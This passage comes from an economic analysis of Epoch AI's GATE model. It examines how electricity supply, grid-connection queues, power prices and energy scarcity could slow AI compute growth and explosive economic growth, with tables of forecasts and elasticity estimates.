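Some of the money saved would go to software research, since better software gets more work from every chip that already has power. But ten times as much research spending makes software progress only 38% faster. Once software has improved tenfold, keeping it doubling every year would take roughly 1,500 times the initial budget, or more than $7 trillion a year, and the cost would keep rising. With power scarce, hardware research would also shift toward improving FLOP per joule, but GATE's equation for hardware research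 covers only FLOP per dollar.

The remaining money would go to the power supply. GATE's planner would order transformers and power stations years in advance, which real companies could do only by trusting a forecast of AI's progress. Slow power construction would therefore probably hold back GATE's economy much less than a real one. GATE's optional addition that makes investors unsure how far automation can go would reduce this advantage.

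### Forecasts with slower growth in computing

GATE's planner treats software and hardware as separate investments, but the history of AI gives some evidence that they slow down together. Whitfill and colleagues use the time horizon, a measure from METR, which tests what AI systems can do. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's spending on computing for research also grew at a steady rate.

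Whitfill and colleagues derive from these trends that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing for research and development. Slower growth in computing reduces the time horizon directly, through smaller training runs, and indirectly, through fewer experiments. Halving the growth rate of computing therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, or reduces it by about 45% if the contribution of human researchers is included.

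The projection uses OpenAI's own spending plans up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that growth then continues at its 2029–2030 rate. Projected computing stays close to its historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

| Milestone | If the trend continues | With slower growth in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of one month, 50% reliability | 2029 | 2033 |
| Tasks of one month, 80% reliability | – | 7 years later than the trend |
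| Tasks of one week, 50% reliability | – | 2 years later than the trend |

Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches the easier ones before the slowdown begins. This matches the calculation for GATE, where a ceiling causes a much longer delay if it arrives when most of the gap remains than if it arrives near the end.

The evidence for the rule is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in computing but share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used the training computing. But the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and if the flattening is real, the delay for one-week tasks becomes seven years instead of two.

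These dates already look too late. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts the 50% time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, AI Futures Project, April 2026) estimates that the time horizon now doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that pace continues, AI would reach one-month tasks (about 170 working hours) in 2027.

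The faster pace also conflicts with the rule's assumption that the time horizon and computing both grow at constant rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. Chip sales are a poor guide to any one company's research computing, but their slower growth makes it harder to explain the acceleration through computing alone. Better training methods or AI's help with research could be responsible.

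The rule also excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more computing. A power ceiling would matter much less in that case. In its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on computing to slow the growth of the time horizon "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. METR also considered substantial automation of AI research likely once the time horizon reached tens of hours, which may now be close.

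If the rule did hold, a power ceiling would slow AI progress considerably. With power fixed and energy efficiency improving 35% a year, computing would grow at about a third of its recent rate. A time horizon that doubles every four months would then double about once a year. It would still grow from 16 hours to one month of work in under four years.

Economic caution could slow the growth of computing even if power were plentiful. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that this growth would soon slow because larger projects take longer to complete and investors prefer to see returns from one project before funding a much bigger one. GATE's adjustment cost represents a form of the first effect, but in the default version its planner never needs to wait for evidence.

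### Can anyone build the power fast enough?

The argument that power will not hold AI back starts with electricity's small share of AI's costs, which lets data-centre owners pay far more than the usual price for it. If solar power costs $1 per watt to install and panels produce a fifth of their rated output on average, a chip that draws one kilowatt would need $5,000 of panels, plus batteries for the night. *GATE* puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000, excluding the building and networking. AI companies could therefore outbid other buyers for turbines, transformers and grid connections.

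The Epoch AI newsletter that played down America's power bottleneck fits this argument. A separate Epoch AI analysis of a national AI project, comparable to the Manhattan Project, found that power for one centralised training run would not be a bottleneck compared with chips "for a while". Such a project could reach a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, instead of the end of the decade. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, the chips for that run would use about 83 TWh, or 38 gigawatts for three months. The run would be less than a third the size of the one GATE requires after a 10,000-fold software gain.

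Existing grids also have spare capacity. Utilities build enough power stations for the few hours of highest demand each year, so some stand idle for most of the year. A study from Duke University found that about 100 gigawatts of new demand could use this capacity if the new customers cut their consumption at peak times. According to Mother Jones (2025), they would need to cut 0.5% of their annual consumption, which is equivalent to switching off completely for about 44 hours a year. The grid could accept this demand in the near term without new power stations or transmission lines, according to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations.

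A hundred gigawatts of spare capacity would meet the demand in most forecasts of American AI this decade. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated in 2025 that AI in the United States would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Huq (2025), writing for S&P Global, reports a joint estimate by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, that demand would rise from 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. But the spare capacity can be used only once, and GATE's default path, which covers the whole world, would use up 100 gigawatts in two years.

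Developers could also avoid local power shortages by spreading a training run across regions, though this would not increase the total power available. In October 2025, Epoch AI illustrated a 10-gigawatt run divided among about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but it expected companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

Most of the evidence against an easy solution concerns the equipment that connects data centres to power. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America generates enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to data centres. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, a commentary from New York University's DRI research institute, reports that waiting times for transformers have grown from 24–30 months to four or five years. It also reports that one Ohio utility has paused all new data-centre connections and that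 nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation.

NYU DRI also reports that American spending on data-centre construction in the first months of 2026 was nearly four times as high as a year earlier. The delays happened despite this spending, which weakens the argument that rich buyers can always get what they need. Paying more can get a company its transformers ahead of other buyers, but it speeds up deliveries overall only when manufacturers build new factories.

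New power stations also face long queues. Mother Jones reported in early 2025 that GE Vernova, the leading American manufacturer of gas turbines, had about a decade of orders. Anthropic points out that American electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades, so the industry had little recent practice at building quickly. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an earlier Epoch AI finding that companies would probably get the chips and capital they need for the largest AI supercomputers but might run short of power by 2030. Power could run short at a single giant site even if the newsletter's more optimistic view of the whole country is right.

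The most useful study for GATE is Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy and Emissions* (2026), which models the US grid under faster data centre growth and separates the next few years from later ones. Supply-chain problems, connection queues and permitting prevent much new generation from opening by 2030, so existing gas and coal plants run for more hours and supply 55–85% of the additional electricity. By 2035 there has been time to build more, and most new capacity is either solar and wind or gas, depending on their costs.

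In Rhodium Group's model, then, American power supply can grow, but only slowly. Other countries can build faster. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, a personal blog and so a weak source, reports that in 2025 the United States added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage, while China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar. If China's new panels and turbines produce about a fifth of their rated output, they supply nearly 90 gigawatts on average. That is more than GATE's default path adds in a year, although China needs most of it for purposes other than AI.

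A supply that grows by a limited number of gigawatts each year fits this evidence better than a fixed ceiling. In the calculation above, this delays full automation by about a year and a half if software keeps doubling. The delay would be longer if the extra power went mainly to countries that lack the most advanced chips, or if the rest of a rapidly growing economy competed for the same electricity.

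## What a rising electricity price would change

A power shortage can raise the price of electricity as well as limit the supply. GATE's planner pays for chips but not for the electricity that runs them. *GATE* lists electricity among the extra costs of running thousands of chips together, but its starting value for hardware efficiency uses only the price of the chip. Estimating the effect of a higher electricity price therefore requires adding the electricity bill to GATE's numbers. The results below are hand calculations, like those for the power ceiling.

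### The yearly cost of a dollar's worth of chips

Owning computing capacity has two costs. The money spent on chips could have earned interest elsewhere, and the chips lose value every year. Running them also takes electricity. For a chip that runs all year:

yearly cost of one FLOP per year = (interest rate + depreciation rate) ÷ hardware efficiency + electricity price ÷ energy efficiency

In GATE, one dollar initially buys chips that perform 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. Owning these chips costs 35 cents a year, with 30% depreciation and the planner's 5% discount rate as the interest rate. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, they use a million joules a year, or 0.28 kilowatt-hours, which costs 2.8 cents at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity is therefore about 7% of the 37.8-cent total.

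If the price of electricity doubled, computing would cost 7% more. GATE's hardware efficiency starts out improving by 27.5% a year, and at that rate cheaper chips would cancel the increase in about four months. If energy efficiency also improved by 40% a year, that would take a little over three months.

Rapid growth would make electricity matter even less at first. People who expect to be much richer soon need a high return to postpone spending, so interest rates rise with growth. In the usual formula, the interest rate equals the discount rate plus the growth rate of consumption times a measure of risk aversion (1.45 in GATE). If consumption grew 20% a year, the interest rate would be 34%, a dollar's worth of chips would cost 64 cents a year, and electricity's share would fall to about 4%.

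### Electricity's share in real data centres

The 7% figure agrees with published estimates. In Epoch AI's cost model, a typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. Electricity makes up about $590 million of that, or 7%, assuming that it costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, and that cooling and other losses add 14% to its power use. Electricity's share is larger if the equipment lasts longer, because the total annual cost is lower. It is under 5% of about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years, and a little over 8% of $7 billion if it lasts seven.

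*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that energy averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy for the final training runs of leading AI systems. When the paper included experiments and the pay of research staff, energy was only 2 to 6% of the total. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) put the cost of chips in leading data centres at roughly ten times the cost of power, which also makes power about 9% of the two combined.

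The formula also gives 9% when it covers the whole data centre. Chips use only about 40% of the power, so the electricity for a dollar's worth of chips costs 6.9 cents once the rest of the data centre's power is included. The training-cost study also found that chips are only about half of the hardware cost, with the rest going to other server parts and networking, so the hardware cost doubles to about 72 cents. Counting the extra power without the extra equipment would give a misleading 17%.

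Because electricity makes up so little of the cost of computing, recent rises in its price hardly affect that cost. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in a year, and that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Even if data-centre owners' electricity prices rose by the full 76%, computing would cost less than 6% more. HEC Paris, a business school, describes a model in which no new power stations open and wholesale prices rise by 20 to 40% in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas. That would raise the cost of computing by at most 3%.

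### What GATE's planner would notice

The electricity bill would barely affect the planner's decisions in GATE, because adjustment costs make hardware so expensive. On the path calculated earlier, where the planner spends $20 trillion a year on computing, data centres draw 220 gigawatts at the start of 2029. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $190 billion a year, or 1% of the budget.

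At a dollar per kilowatt-hour, the electricity bill would be $1.9 trillion. If the planner took this money from the chip budget, the hardware added in 2029 would fall only from 95% to 92% of the existing stock. The fourth root in the adjustment-cost formula makes this drop smaller.

Users of the interactive version might try to represent expensive electricity by lowering the starting value of hardware efficiency, which they can set between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹. For electricity at a dollar per kilowatt-hour, the equivalent value would be about 5.6 × 10¹⁷. This exaggerates the effect because the model would apply the adjustment cost to the electricity as if it were extra chips, and in 2025 that cost multiplies every dollar about 35-fold. First-year additions to the stock would fall from 190% to 158%, although the actual electricity bill would take only about 1% of the budget at the start of that year.

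### When electricity becomes a large cost

As in Davidson's model, electricity's share of the cost depends on whether energy efficiency keeps up with hardware efficiency. If hardware efficiency improves at GATE's starting rate and energy efficiency at its recent rate, the share falls from 7% to 3% in ten years. A large fall in chip prices would raise the share.

This could happen without any new technology. An H100 sells for about $30,000, but *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* cites an estimate by the investment bank Raymond James that one of Nvidia's chips costs the company $3,320 to make. Suppose competition cut chip prices tenfold while the chips stayed the same. The hardware for a given amount of computing would fall from 35 cents a year to 3.5 cents, but the electricity would still cost 2.8 cents, or 44% of the new total. Computing would therefore become only six times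 cheaper.

The table compares the two situations, with energy efficiency held constant in each. The waiting times are how long chip prices would have to keep falling, at 27.5% a year, to offset the higher electricity price.

| Electricity price per kWh | Extra cost with today's chips | Time to offset it | Extra cost if chips are ten times cheaper | Time to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 7% | 4 months | 44% | 6.5 years |
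| $0.30 | 15% | 9 months | 88% | Never |
| $1.00 | 66% | 5 years | 400% | Never |

"Never" means that electricity alone would cost more than hardware and electricity together did before the price rose. Only more energy-efficient chips could then bring the total cost back down.

### The electricity price inside GATE's hardware limit

Epoch AI used an electricity price in one place in GATE, to derive the default maximum for hardware efficiency. It multiplied the highest energy efficiency it expects from current chip technology, 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, by the joules a dollar would buy if electricity fell to one cent per kilowatt-hour. Spreading the result over ten years of use and rounding gives a limit of 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting value. If electricity stayed at ten cents, the limit would be 10²².

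Another reason to think the limit is too high is that *GATE* calculates it from the figure of 5 × 10¹⁵, which is for 4-bit numbers. GATE's figure for the H100 is for 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. *GATE* also gives a 16-bit figure for the limit, 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. With that figure and electricity at ten cents, the limit would be about 10²¹, the lowest value that users can choose.

The limit matters because progress slows as hardware approaches it. GATE multiplies the growth rate of hardware efficiency by the share of the distance still to go, counted in orders of magnitude:

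slowdown factor = (log of the limit − log of current efficiency) ÷ (log of the limit − log of starting efficiency)

The factor starts at 1 whatever the limit, so a high electricity price does not affect the first year of hardware progress. After hardware improves a hundredfold, the factor is 0.6 with a limit of 10²³ and 0.5 with a limit of 10²². The next table applies GATE's equation with a research budget of $1 trillion a year, ten times the starting level.

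| Gain in hardware efficiency | Limit of 10²³ (electricity at $0.01) | Limit of 10²² (electricity at $0.10) | Limit of 10²¹ (16-bit chips, $0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7.4 years | 7.7 years | 8.1 years |
| 100-fold | 19 years | 21 years | 25 years |
| 1,000-fold | 38 years | 47 years | Never |

During a takeoff that lasts five or ten years, the electricity price assumed in the hardware efficiency limit would delay hardware progress by a few months at most. It would matter more for the size of the economy afterwards, because the compute stock that a given budget can maintain is proportional to hardware efficiency. Maintaining a compute stock as large as GATE's heat limit allows would take about 13 times today's world output each year with the default efficiency limit, and 130 times with a limit of 10²².

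GATE's limit on hardware efficiency is also inconsistent with the rest of the model. The limit is based on how much computing a dollar of electricity can buy, but everywhere else in GATE, hardware efficiency means how much computing a dollar of chips can buy. Chips can be cheap even when electricity is expensive. A model with a separate electricity bill should have one limit on hardware efficiency, based on manufacturing costs, and another on energy efficiency. Otherwise it would count the electricity price twice.

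If a model counted hardware and electricity costs separately, electricity could become the larger cost even if Epoch AI's optimistic technical assumptions held. Suppose hardware efficiency reached 10²³ and energy efficiency reached 5 × 10¹⁵. At today's price, electricity would then cost 56 cents for every 35 cents of yearly hardware cost, or 61% of the total, so doubling the price would raise the total by 61%. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, electricity's share would be 14%.

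### A high price and a missing connection

All of these results assume that anyone who pays the price can get the power. A higher price then raises the cost of every FLOP, and the planner buys slightly fewer chips. Rationing instead limits how many chips can run, no matter what their owners would pay.

AI companies could afford very high electricity prices. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, estimate that selling the use of AI models can bring in $100 billion a year for each gigawatt of computing. After paying for the data centre, the owner would have roughly $10 left for every kilowatt-hour, a hundred times today's price. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research to companies in this market, and the estimate describes an unusually profitable moment for the best models. Even with a fifth of that revenue, an owner could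 pay more than a dollar per kilowatt-hour, so no likely price increase would persuade such a company to use much less power.

Access to the American grid depends on a queue. If it depended on price, AI companies would have little trouble getting electricity. According to Works in Progress, regulators require grid operators to study connection requests in the order they arrive, for almost no charge. The median power station that connected in 2005 had waited less than 20 months, but by 2023 the median wait was 55 months. Large users of electricity face a similar queue. In October 2025, data centres requesting 143.5 gigawatts were waiting to join the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 gigawatts.

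The length of the grid-connection queue exaggerates the shortage. Applying costs little, so developers file requests for projects without customers, or for the same project in several places. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) makes this objection to forecasts of data-centre demand that rely on queue data. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests they made since 2000. Serious projects still have to wait while engineers study the requests ahead of them.

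Electricity prices can therefore stay moderate while power is very hard to get. Regulators also cap wholesale prices on all the major American grids, so prices don't fully reflect a shortage. Putting the observed price into the cost formula would suggest that electricity hardly matters to AI, even in a region where a new data centre waits years for power.

A one-month delay in getting power costs a chip owner about as much as doubling the electricity price for a year. Each dollar's worth of chips costs its owner 35 cents a year in interest and depreciation, or about 2.9 cents a month, whether or not the chips run. Doubling the electricity price adds 2.8 cents a year.

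Price and rationing also lead to different decisions about old chips. At the rates of progress used above, a new chip in 2030 would perform 5.4 times as many operations per joule as one from 2025. With enough power available, the owner would keep the old chip running until electricity reached about 46 cents per kilowatt-hour, because below that price powering it costs less than buying and running a replacement. Under a power ceiling, the old chip would use power that could support 5.4 times as much computing on a new chip, so the owner would have a reason to scrap it even if electricity were cheap.

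### Buying a way around the queue

Companies can avoid the queue by building power stations next to their data centres. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost at about $5 billion for each gigawatt of computing. By the method in Epoch AI's cost model, that comes to about $650 million a year if the plant lasts as long as the buildings. This would add 8% to the yearly cost of the data centre even if the owner saved nothing on its grid bill. Avoiding the queue therefore costs about as much as a doubling of the electricity price, which AI companies can easily afford.

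They are already doing this on a large scale. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding orders for equipment to power AI on site, about 20 of them from the second quarter of 2026. But they expect only about three gigawatts of American computing capacity to run on such power by the end of 2026. An air-pollution permit can take a year or more even in the fastest states, and pipelines and skilled workers are also in short supply. Permit delays forced Oracle's Project Jupiter to switch from gas generators to less polluting fuel cells.

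Paying more shortens the wait somewhat. Epoch AI reports that small gas turbines derived from jet engines can cost over 50% more than larger, more efficient plants but take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 for those plants. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, however, puts delivery times for gas turbines at close to seven years. The difference probably depends on the type of turbine and when the buyer joined the manufacturer's queue.

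Ho and his colleagues conclude that power bottlenecks will add months, not years, to the construction of American data centres. They assume that American AI needs about 100 gigawatts by 2030, far less than GATE's planner would use. GATE's default path adds roughly 50 gigawatts each year. On-site plants to supply that much power would cost $250 billion a year, only about 1% of the planner's budget for computing. But GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest manufacturers of gas turbines, together plan to make only about 54 gigawatts of them a year by 2028. The planner would need nearly all of that output, which the manufacturers also sell to utilities around the world.

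Power costs AI companies both the price per kilowatt-hour and the value of the computing they lose while waiting for it, and the second cost is currently much larger. Works in Progress proposes that grid operators let developers bid for places in a faster connection queue. The auction would replace part of the wait with a payment and put the most valuable projects first. Economists could also use the bids to estimate how much another gigawatt is worth to AI companies, which they cannot learn from today's electricity prices.

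## Energy as an input to all production

Data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Factories, vehicles, farms and buildings use the rest, and they burn fuel directly as well. An economy that replaced workers with AI would also have to power the robots that do physical work. An energy shortage could therefore limit output even if every AI chip had enough electricity.

The overview of *GATE* lists energy limits among the model's constraints, but those limits apply only to chips. Scarce energy can limit the rest of the simulated economy only through the fixed factor, F.

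### GATE's fixed factor

F stands for land or natural resources. Epoch AI gives it a starting value of 1 trillion, which has no effect because Epoch sets the constant A so that the formula matches today's world output. F's exponent, μ, is 0 by default, and users can raise it up to 0.3. In a competitive economy, an input's exponent equals its share of total costs, so a user who wanted F to represent energy might set μ to about 0.05.

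If machinery and labour both grow tenfold while F stays the same, output grows 8.9-fold when μ is 0.05 and fivefold when μ is 0.3. As with Korinek and Suh's fixed input, a scarce F slows the growth of output but doesn't cap it.

After full automation, when human labour hardly matters, GATE's equations give a simple rule for long-run growth:

growth of output ≈ [(1 − α − μ) ÷ μ] × growth of effective compute per dollar

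With α at 0.35 and μ at its maximum of 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.2. Even with no software progress, hardware improving at GATE's starting rate of 27.5% a year would then support output growth of about 33% a year. That is still explosive, and growth fades only when technology stops improving.

### When other inputs cannot replace energy

GATE's formula lets machines and workers replace the fixed factor quite easily, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. A lower elasticity leads to a very different result. Suppose output, Y, depends on energy, E, and on a bundle of everything else, X, which includes machines, people and digital workers. With all three measured as multiples of their starting values:

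Y = [(1 − s) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + s × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else, and s is energy's share of costs at the start. When σ is below 1, the exponent on X is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as X grows. If X grows without limit and E stays at 1, only s remains inside the brackets:

highest possible output = s^(σ/(σ−1)) = s^(−σ/(1−σ))

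The table shows how much output rises when everything except energy grows, with s at 5%.

| Elasticity (σ) | Everything else grows 2-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in GATE) | 1.9-fold | 8.9-fold | 79-fold | No maximum |
| 0.5 | 1.9-fold | 6.9-fold | 17-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.7-fold | 2.1-fold | 2.1-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 0.02 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

When other inputs double, elasticities of 1 and 0.5 give almost the same result, so we might not be able to tell from data on a slowly growing economy which is right. An economy growing 30% a year would use up the 20-fold margin in about 11 years, the 2.1-fold margin in less than three years, and the 6% margin in less than three months.

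Energy could limit growth despite its small share of costs, because that share rises as energy becomes scarce. If output doubles while the energy supply stays fixed, and the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, the price of energy rises fourfold and its share of costs rises from 5% to 10%. If σ is 0.2, the price rises 32-fold and the share reaches 80%.

The maximum rises in proportion to the energy supply, and also in proportion to energy-saving technology, which gets more useful work from each joule:

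highest possible output = s^(−σ/(1−σ)) × energy supply × energy-saving technology

Anyone who argues that energy will not limit growth has to show that one of these three terms can rise quickly enough.

### How easily the economy has replaced energy

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (*Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, 2019) fitted a function of this kind to American data from 1949 to 2009, using fossil fuels as the energy input. Spending on fossil energy as a share of output rose and fell almost in step with the price, especially during the oil shocks of the 1970s. If businesses could easily have switched to other inputs, they would have bought much less fuel when it became expensive, and the share would have risen less.

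Hassler and colleagues estimated the elasticity with two statistical methods and got 0.054 and 0.005, both close to zero. A much higher value would imply that energy-saving technology fluctuated implausibly from year to year. Other researchers have used higher values, though some of these apply to longer periods.

| Basis for the value | Elasticity | Highest output with a fixed energy supply (s = 5%) |
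|---|---|---|
| Hassler and colleagues, non-linear method | 0.005 | 1.5% above the start |
| Hassler and colleagues, linear method | 0.054 | 19% above the start |
| Earlier studies of the short run, which Hassler and colleagues used as a starting assumption | 0.2 | 2.1-fold |
| Climate-economy models that advance five or ten years at a time | 0.4 to 0.5 | 7-fold to 20-fold |

The values differ mainly because replacing energy takes time. A furnace or lorry needs a certain amount of energy to run, however many people its owner hires, so the owner can save energy only by buying a more efficient one. Casey (2017) represents this with a putty-clay model, in which a business can choose how much energy a machine will need only before buying it. This lets the model match both the weak short-run response of energy use and the stronger long-run one.

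Researchers also seem to shift their effort between saving energy and making capital and labour more productive. According to Hassler and colleagues, energy-saving technology improved by 0.1% a year before 1973 and by 2.54% a year afterwards. The productivity of capital and labour grew more slowly when energy-saving technology grew faster.

In their model, fossil energy's share of output would climb towards 100% if energy-saving technology improved at a fixed rate that was too slow. When research responds to scarcity, the share settles at around 7% in the long run and consumption grows by about 1.9% a year. In one simple version, businesses that can choose their technology in advance behave as if the elasticity were 1, even though it is below 1 once they have chosen. GATE's formula for F therefore describes an economy that has had time to redirect its research.

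A takeoff may be too short for energy-saving technology to improve much. At 2.54% a year, the technology takes 28 years to double, and a takeoff could be over in five or ten. AI might do the research much faster, but we can't tell how much faster from the historical data. The estimates also come from one country, cover only fossil fuels and describe an economy that never grew at close to 30% a year. For a ten-year takeoff, I would treat any elasticity from near zero to 0.5 as possible. With fixed energy, maximum output could then be anywhere from a few per cent above today's level to 20 times that level.

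### The objection to explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth, two years before they and colleagues released GATE. The main argument in favour is the loop that GATE simulates, in which higher output pays for more digital workers and machines. The energy objection is that this loop breaks if production also needs an input that investment cannot expand.

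Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates if the exponents on all expandable inputs add up to more than about 0.68. The threshold depends on how quickly new ideas, which make all inputs more productive, get harder to find, and they use an estimate for the United States. The exponents on capital and labour add up to well above 0.68 today. Even GATE's strongest fixed factor, with μ at 0.3, would leave 0.7 for the expandable inputs, just above the threshold.

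If σ is below 1, that margin shrinks as energy's share of costs rises, because the combined weight of the other inputs falls. The condition fails once energy's share exceeds 32%. With a fixed energy supply and a starting share of 5%, this happens when growth in the other inputs has raised output to 6.4 times its starting level if σ is 0.5, 1.59 times if σ is 0.2, and 1.04 times if σ is 0.02. Growth could still be fast for a while afterwards, but it would no longer reinforce itself.

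Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate the odds of a new bottleneck. Economic growth has sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since the first farming societies, and one major bottleneck has appeared since then, the slowing growth of the human population. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another appears before growth speeds up tenfold again. After looking at land, energy and capital individually, they lower the figure substantially and judge it "unlikely" that such a bottleneck would block explosive growth.

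### How much energy sunlight could supply

Erdil and Besiroglu's main evidence on energy is that, by their figures, the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much solar power as humanity uses. Built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, which leaves room for nearly a hundredfold expansion. They use this smaller margin and assume that each dollar of output needs as much energy and land as it does now. They conclude that explosive growth is still possible if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less. This conclusion is slightly generous, since a hundredfold rise over 20 years averages 26% a year, but uneven growth could pass 30% in some years.

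*The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, a LessWrong post, estimates that covering all land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times the figure it gives for current energy use. If energy use grew 30% a year, it would take 22 years to reach that level, so there is enough sunlight for a takeoff.

However, the formula for maximum output counts only energy that people can already use, so sunlight falling on bare desert does not raise this year's maximum. The size of the margin limits how long growth could continue, but explosive growth also depends on the speed of construction.

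### How fast the supply could grow

Energy supply can be accumulated, since factories make solar panels, which can power more factories. Erdil and Besiroglu apply this reasoning to physical capital in general. They calculate that slow investment would block explosive growth only if it were much slower than growth in the rest of the economy. China has sustained economic growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require twice that peak rate, though AI would help achieve it.

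The next table applies the bound to a ten-year takeoff. It shows the highest possible average output growth if energy-saving technology improves at its post-1973 rate of 2.54% a year and every other input is unlimited.

| Growth of energy supply | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% a year | 11% a year | 38% a year |
| 10% a year | 13% a year | 22% a year | 52% a year |
| 30% a year | 34% a year | 44% a year | 80% a year |

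If the elasticity σ is 0.5, the economy could grow explosively for a decade without any more energy. At the lower elasticities, if energy supply grew at China's sustained pace, the economy could grow very fast by any historical standard, but not explosively.

Expanding the world's energy supply by 30% in a year would mean adding almost 5 terawatts. The wind and solar capacity that China reportedly installed in 2025 supplies about 90 gigawatts on average, around a fiftieth of that. The real gap is smaller, perhaps by half or more, but still very large, because electricity does more useful work per joule than fuel burned in an engine or a boiler.

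The LessWrong post argues that an automated economy could build much faster. It uses energy payback time, the time a power source needs to produce as much energy as its construction used. A solar panel with an energy payback time of one year can supply the energy for at most one new panel a year, which limits how fast a solar-powered economy can grow. Using American data on what each industry buys from the others, the post estimates a maximum continuously compounded growth rate of 0.48 a year, or about 62% annual growth, for an economy that runs on electricity from today's solar technology. With the present mix of fuels, the economy could more than triple each year, but carbon dioxide emissions would become enormous long before the fuel ran out.

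The post also describes a minimal solar power system designed to last one year instead of 25, with thin panels that use less material. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Allowing for construction delays and the energy needed to build the factories, the energy supply could double in a little over two weeks. Some of the technology is not yet in large-scale use. The author worked out the design with help from Anthropic's Claude and warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might not need caesium.

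Even the 62% figure would be enough for explosive growth at any elasticity in the table. But it is based on the assumption that robots and computers have already replaced all human labour and that factories run at emergency levels, so it applies after full automation. The period before that is harder, while people still do the building. If an energy shortage stopped growth during that period, the economy might be slow to reach the point where energy supply could expand this quickly.

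### Producing more with less energy

Output can also grow without extra energy if each unit of output requires less energy. With a fixed energy supply and an elasticity near zero, explosive growth would require energy-saving technology to improve by about 30% a year, roughly 12 times the rate after 1973. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation conservatively assumes no improvement.

Some of AI's effects would reduce energy use per dollar of output, because software, entertainment and advice need little energy beyond computing, and a digital worker does not commute or need a heated office. But powering the chips would raise it. With GATE's default settings and 2025 technology, the chips needed to run as many digital workers as there are human workers would draw 5.5 terawatts, about a third of humanity's energy use. If those digital workers replaced people but used as much machinery and transport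 as people do, energy use per dollar of output would also rise by about a third. Chips ten times more energy-efficient would reduce the increase to about 3%, but robots would add to it.

*A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (2025) measures the "economic productivity of energy", the dollars of output an economy produces per kilowatt-hour. According to the paper, this measure has fallen before, when profitable but energy-intensive machines spread. Businesses adopt machines to save money, and when energy is cheap, a machine can save money even if it wastes energy.

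Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, find a similar pattern in a global model. As people accumulate machines and skills, their use of a scarce resource rises for a long time, even though research reduces the amount needed per unit of output. A takeoff would compress decades of accumulation into a few years, so total energy use would probably rise steeply even if energy use per dollar of output fell.

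### Why GATE leaves out general technical progress

GATE holds A constant, so AI raises output by adding labour, not by speeding up research outside chips and software. *GATE* acknowledges that this could make its growth estimates too low, and Potlogea and Ho make the same point.

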